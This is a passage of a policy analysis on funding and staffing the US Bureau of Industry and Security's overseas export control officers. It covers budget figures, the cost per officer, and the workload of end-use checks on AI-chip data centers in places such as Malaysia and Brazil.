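BIS's funding has been unsteady. In March 2025 the administration cut more than 10% of the bureau's budget, according to a senator cited in Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025). About two months later it requested the largest increase in the bureau's history. The House Appropriations Committee supported the full $303 million request, but its Senate counterpart approved $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress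 settled on $235 million, which gave BIS about 39% of the requested increase.

The two committees are closer this time. In May 2026 the House committee voted 32 to 28 for a bill with the full $450 million (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's November draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), provides $414 million, still 76% more than BIS has now. A large increase therefore looks likely, though the Senate draft reserves none of the money for posts abroad.

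As of December 8, 2026, Congress had not made a final decision. BIS was operating under a stopgap law that runs through December 11, according to Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), proposed by House appropriators, would extend the stopgap to March 19, 2027, and provide full-year money for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for BIS.

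Under a stopgap, an agency normally can spend only at the previous year's rate and cannot start new activities. BIS could therefore keep filling the 25 positions but probably could not start on the other 40 before spring. If it also follows its practice of sending no Sentinel teams during a stopgap, none will visit Brazil in the first four months of the new license rule.

### What 40 more officers would cost

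The 2027 request would add 370 enforcement positions. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* reports that BIS wants 290 agents and 23 support specialists for nearly $152 million. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm, lists another 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases. These three groups add up to 370, so the 40 new officers abroad are probably among the 290 agents. If so, about 250 agents would work in the United States, although the law firm describes all 290 as domestic.

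BIS has not published the cost of one officer abroad, but its 2026 budget request allows a rough estimate. The request assigned $19.5 million to "overseas enforcement" in a year when BIS planned to have 30 officers, or about $650,000 each. This estimate is too high if the $19.5 million also covers other work, such as Sentinel trips. At $650,000 each, 40 officers would cost $26 million a year, or about 15% of the $179 million increase that BIS wants for enforcement.

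### What a new post requires

Besides funding, BIS needs the US ambassador's approval for each new position at an embassy. The host government can also limit the embassy's size or refuse to accept a particular diplomat. BIS then needs secure office space, which may be scarce in an old or crowded embassy, and housing for the officer's family. The spending bills also let BIS pay for dependents' medical care, locally hired staff and vehicles.

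A country that lets BIS open an office may still not allow inspections, as BIS found in Beijing. Before agreeing to a new post, BIS could ask the host government to commit to allowing site visits. Kamlager-Dove's amendment would have BIS and the State Department choose locations together so that every region is covered, but it would not require such a commitment.

Recruiting experienced officers may be the hardest requirement to meet. BIS had about 150 criminal investigators in mid-2025. Most export control officers come from this group, and 40 officers would be more than a quarter of it. Field agents were handling an average of 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work. Sending 40 agents abroad would leave their colleagues with roughly 900 more cases until replacements were ready.

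BIS could also hire from outside, but it would have to keep recruiting, because officers stay only two to five years. With 65 posts, between 13 and 32 officers would leave in a typical year.

### How many checks can one officer make?

Officers made about 88% of BIS's 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, an average of 147 for each of the eleven positions, or about three a week. This assumes that every position was filled all year. If any were vacant, the average per officer was higher.

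The figures for fiscal year 2024, when BIS completed just over 1,440 checks, give a somewhat lower result. If officers again made 88% of the checks, each made about 115 on average if there were eleven officers, or 141 if there were nine. The findings in Kamlager-Dove's amendment attribute all of that year's checks to the officers, but BIS attributes them to its whole enforcement unit, which also sends Sentinel teams.

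The table compares 147 checks with the number needed in Malaysia, which has 55 operating data centers. BIS has not published how many license applications it expects for chips going there, so the table uses an assumed 150 a year, with a visit to one applicant in five. The other assumptions are that BIS visits every data center once a year and returns to one in five, and that each of these visits takes as long as two ordinary checks because the inspector has to test a sample of chips.

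| Work in Malaysia in one year | Visits | Equivalent in ordinary checks |
|---|---|---|
| First visits to 55 data centers | 55 | 110 |
| Return visits | 11 | 22 |
| Pre-license checks | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 96 | 162 |

Malaysia alone would then need slightly more than one full-time officer, and about two once all 117 approved projects are open. The officer in Singapore also covers seven other countries. BIS could reduce the work by skipping data centers without restricted chips, or by using remote location checks to decide which sites need a visit.

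Visiting one applicant in five would be a large change from current practice. BIS received more than 45,000 license applications worldwide in 2024, according to the amendment's findings. It made 54 pre-license checks in fiscal year 2025, or about one for every 830 applications. Most of those applications did not involve AI chips, and many came from buyers BIS already knew.

More officers abroad would also create more work for staff in Washington. At the current average per officer, 65 officers could make almost 9,600 checks a year. If BIS still had only eight specialists to select the checks, each specialist would have to select about five every working day and then process the results. The 57 additional positions for leads and prosecutions may therefore matter as much as the posts abroad.

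### No long-term staffing plan

BIS has not shown how it arrived at 30 officers in 2025 or 65 in 2026. GAO reported in June 2025 that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and could not document how it had calculated the positions in its annual requests. The last bureau-wide planning effort, in 2016, measured how long each kind of work took and recommended staffing for fiscal years 2018–2022. BIS stopped mentioning that plan in its budget requests after 2017, and the employees who had worked on it had left by the time GAO asked about it.

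BIS officials told GAO that an unstable budget discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. The cut and the record request in 2025 partly support this. But BIS could write one plan for a small budget and another for a large one, and Congress would then know which posts BIS would open first. BIS wrote a workload assessment in March 2024 but did not give GAO the model behind it.

Public evidence on staff losses is limited. According to GAO, 52 of BIS's 585 funded positions (9%) were vacant at the end of fiscal year 2024, with vacancies spread evenly across enforcement, licensing and the technology supply chain office. The figures do not show how many people had resigned or whether the vacant jobs were new, and they predate the 2025 budget cut.

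BIS's enforcement unit gained 76 positions between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. BIS now wants to add nearly five times that many in one year. It would have to find, vet and train the recruits while the existing agents kept up with their cases.

### More posts or something else?

Kessler and Kamlager-Dove both support more posts. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, points out in *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* that one officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region central to chip smuggling. The argument for more posts is strongest for pre-license checks and quick return visits, which require someone nearby.

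Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by Sheppard Mullin, argues that enforcement agents pay for themselves by bringing in three to ten times their cost in fines each year. Fines vary too much from year to year to support such a steady return. According to Kessler, BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. With about 150 agents, that is roughly $107,000 per agent in the first year and $2.2 million in the second. The argument is weaker still for officers abroad, because a front company in Johor that has shipped its servers to China is unlikely to pay a fine. If officers are worth their cost because they stop diversion, BIS should justify them on that basis.

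Heritage criticizes BIS for relying on data systems from 2006 and 2008, and ARI wants modern systems as well as more officers. A June 2026 amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would authorize $25 million a year for such systems out of BIS's existing funds, close to the estimated cost of 40 officers. Kessler's July testimony on the 2027 budget did not mention any money for them. Better systems would help every officer by finding suspicious buyers sooner and reminding analysts of unfinished follow-up, but they cannot confirm that a server is in its rack.

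In its 2026 request, BIS argues for Sentinel trips as a way to reach areas no officer covers. A team making 25 to 30 checks a week would complete about as many in three two-week trips as an officer does in a year. Trips are therefore an efficient way to count servers at known sites, but a team can seldom arrive in time for a pre-license check. Avellar and Grunewald would have private auditors do some of the routine inspections, but BIS would have to accredit them first.

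Another objection, from Sheppard Mullin, is that the 2027 request does nothing about the existing backlog of license applications. The request would add 38 engineers and technical experts to the licensing unit, but mainly to support enforcement cases. BIS also wrote the request months before the November license rule. If applications pile up in Washington, faster visits abroad will not get chips to honest buyers sooner.

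BIS can probably afford both officers and data systems, which together would take about $51 million of a $179 million increase. It is shorter of experienced agents than of money, so the order in which it opens posts matters more than whether it reaches 65. The work that only a nearby officer can do is growing fastest in the countries covered by the November rule. That favors adding a second officer for Southeast Asia and a first one for Brazil. An officer in Panama City, one of the six advertised locations, could reach São Paulo within the 14-day limit, but the trip is about 5,000 kilometers, and the same officer would probably have to cover much of Latin America.
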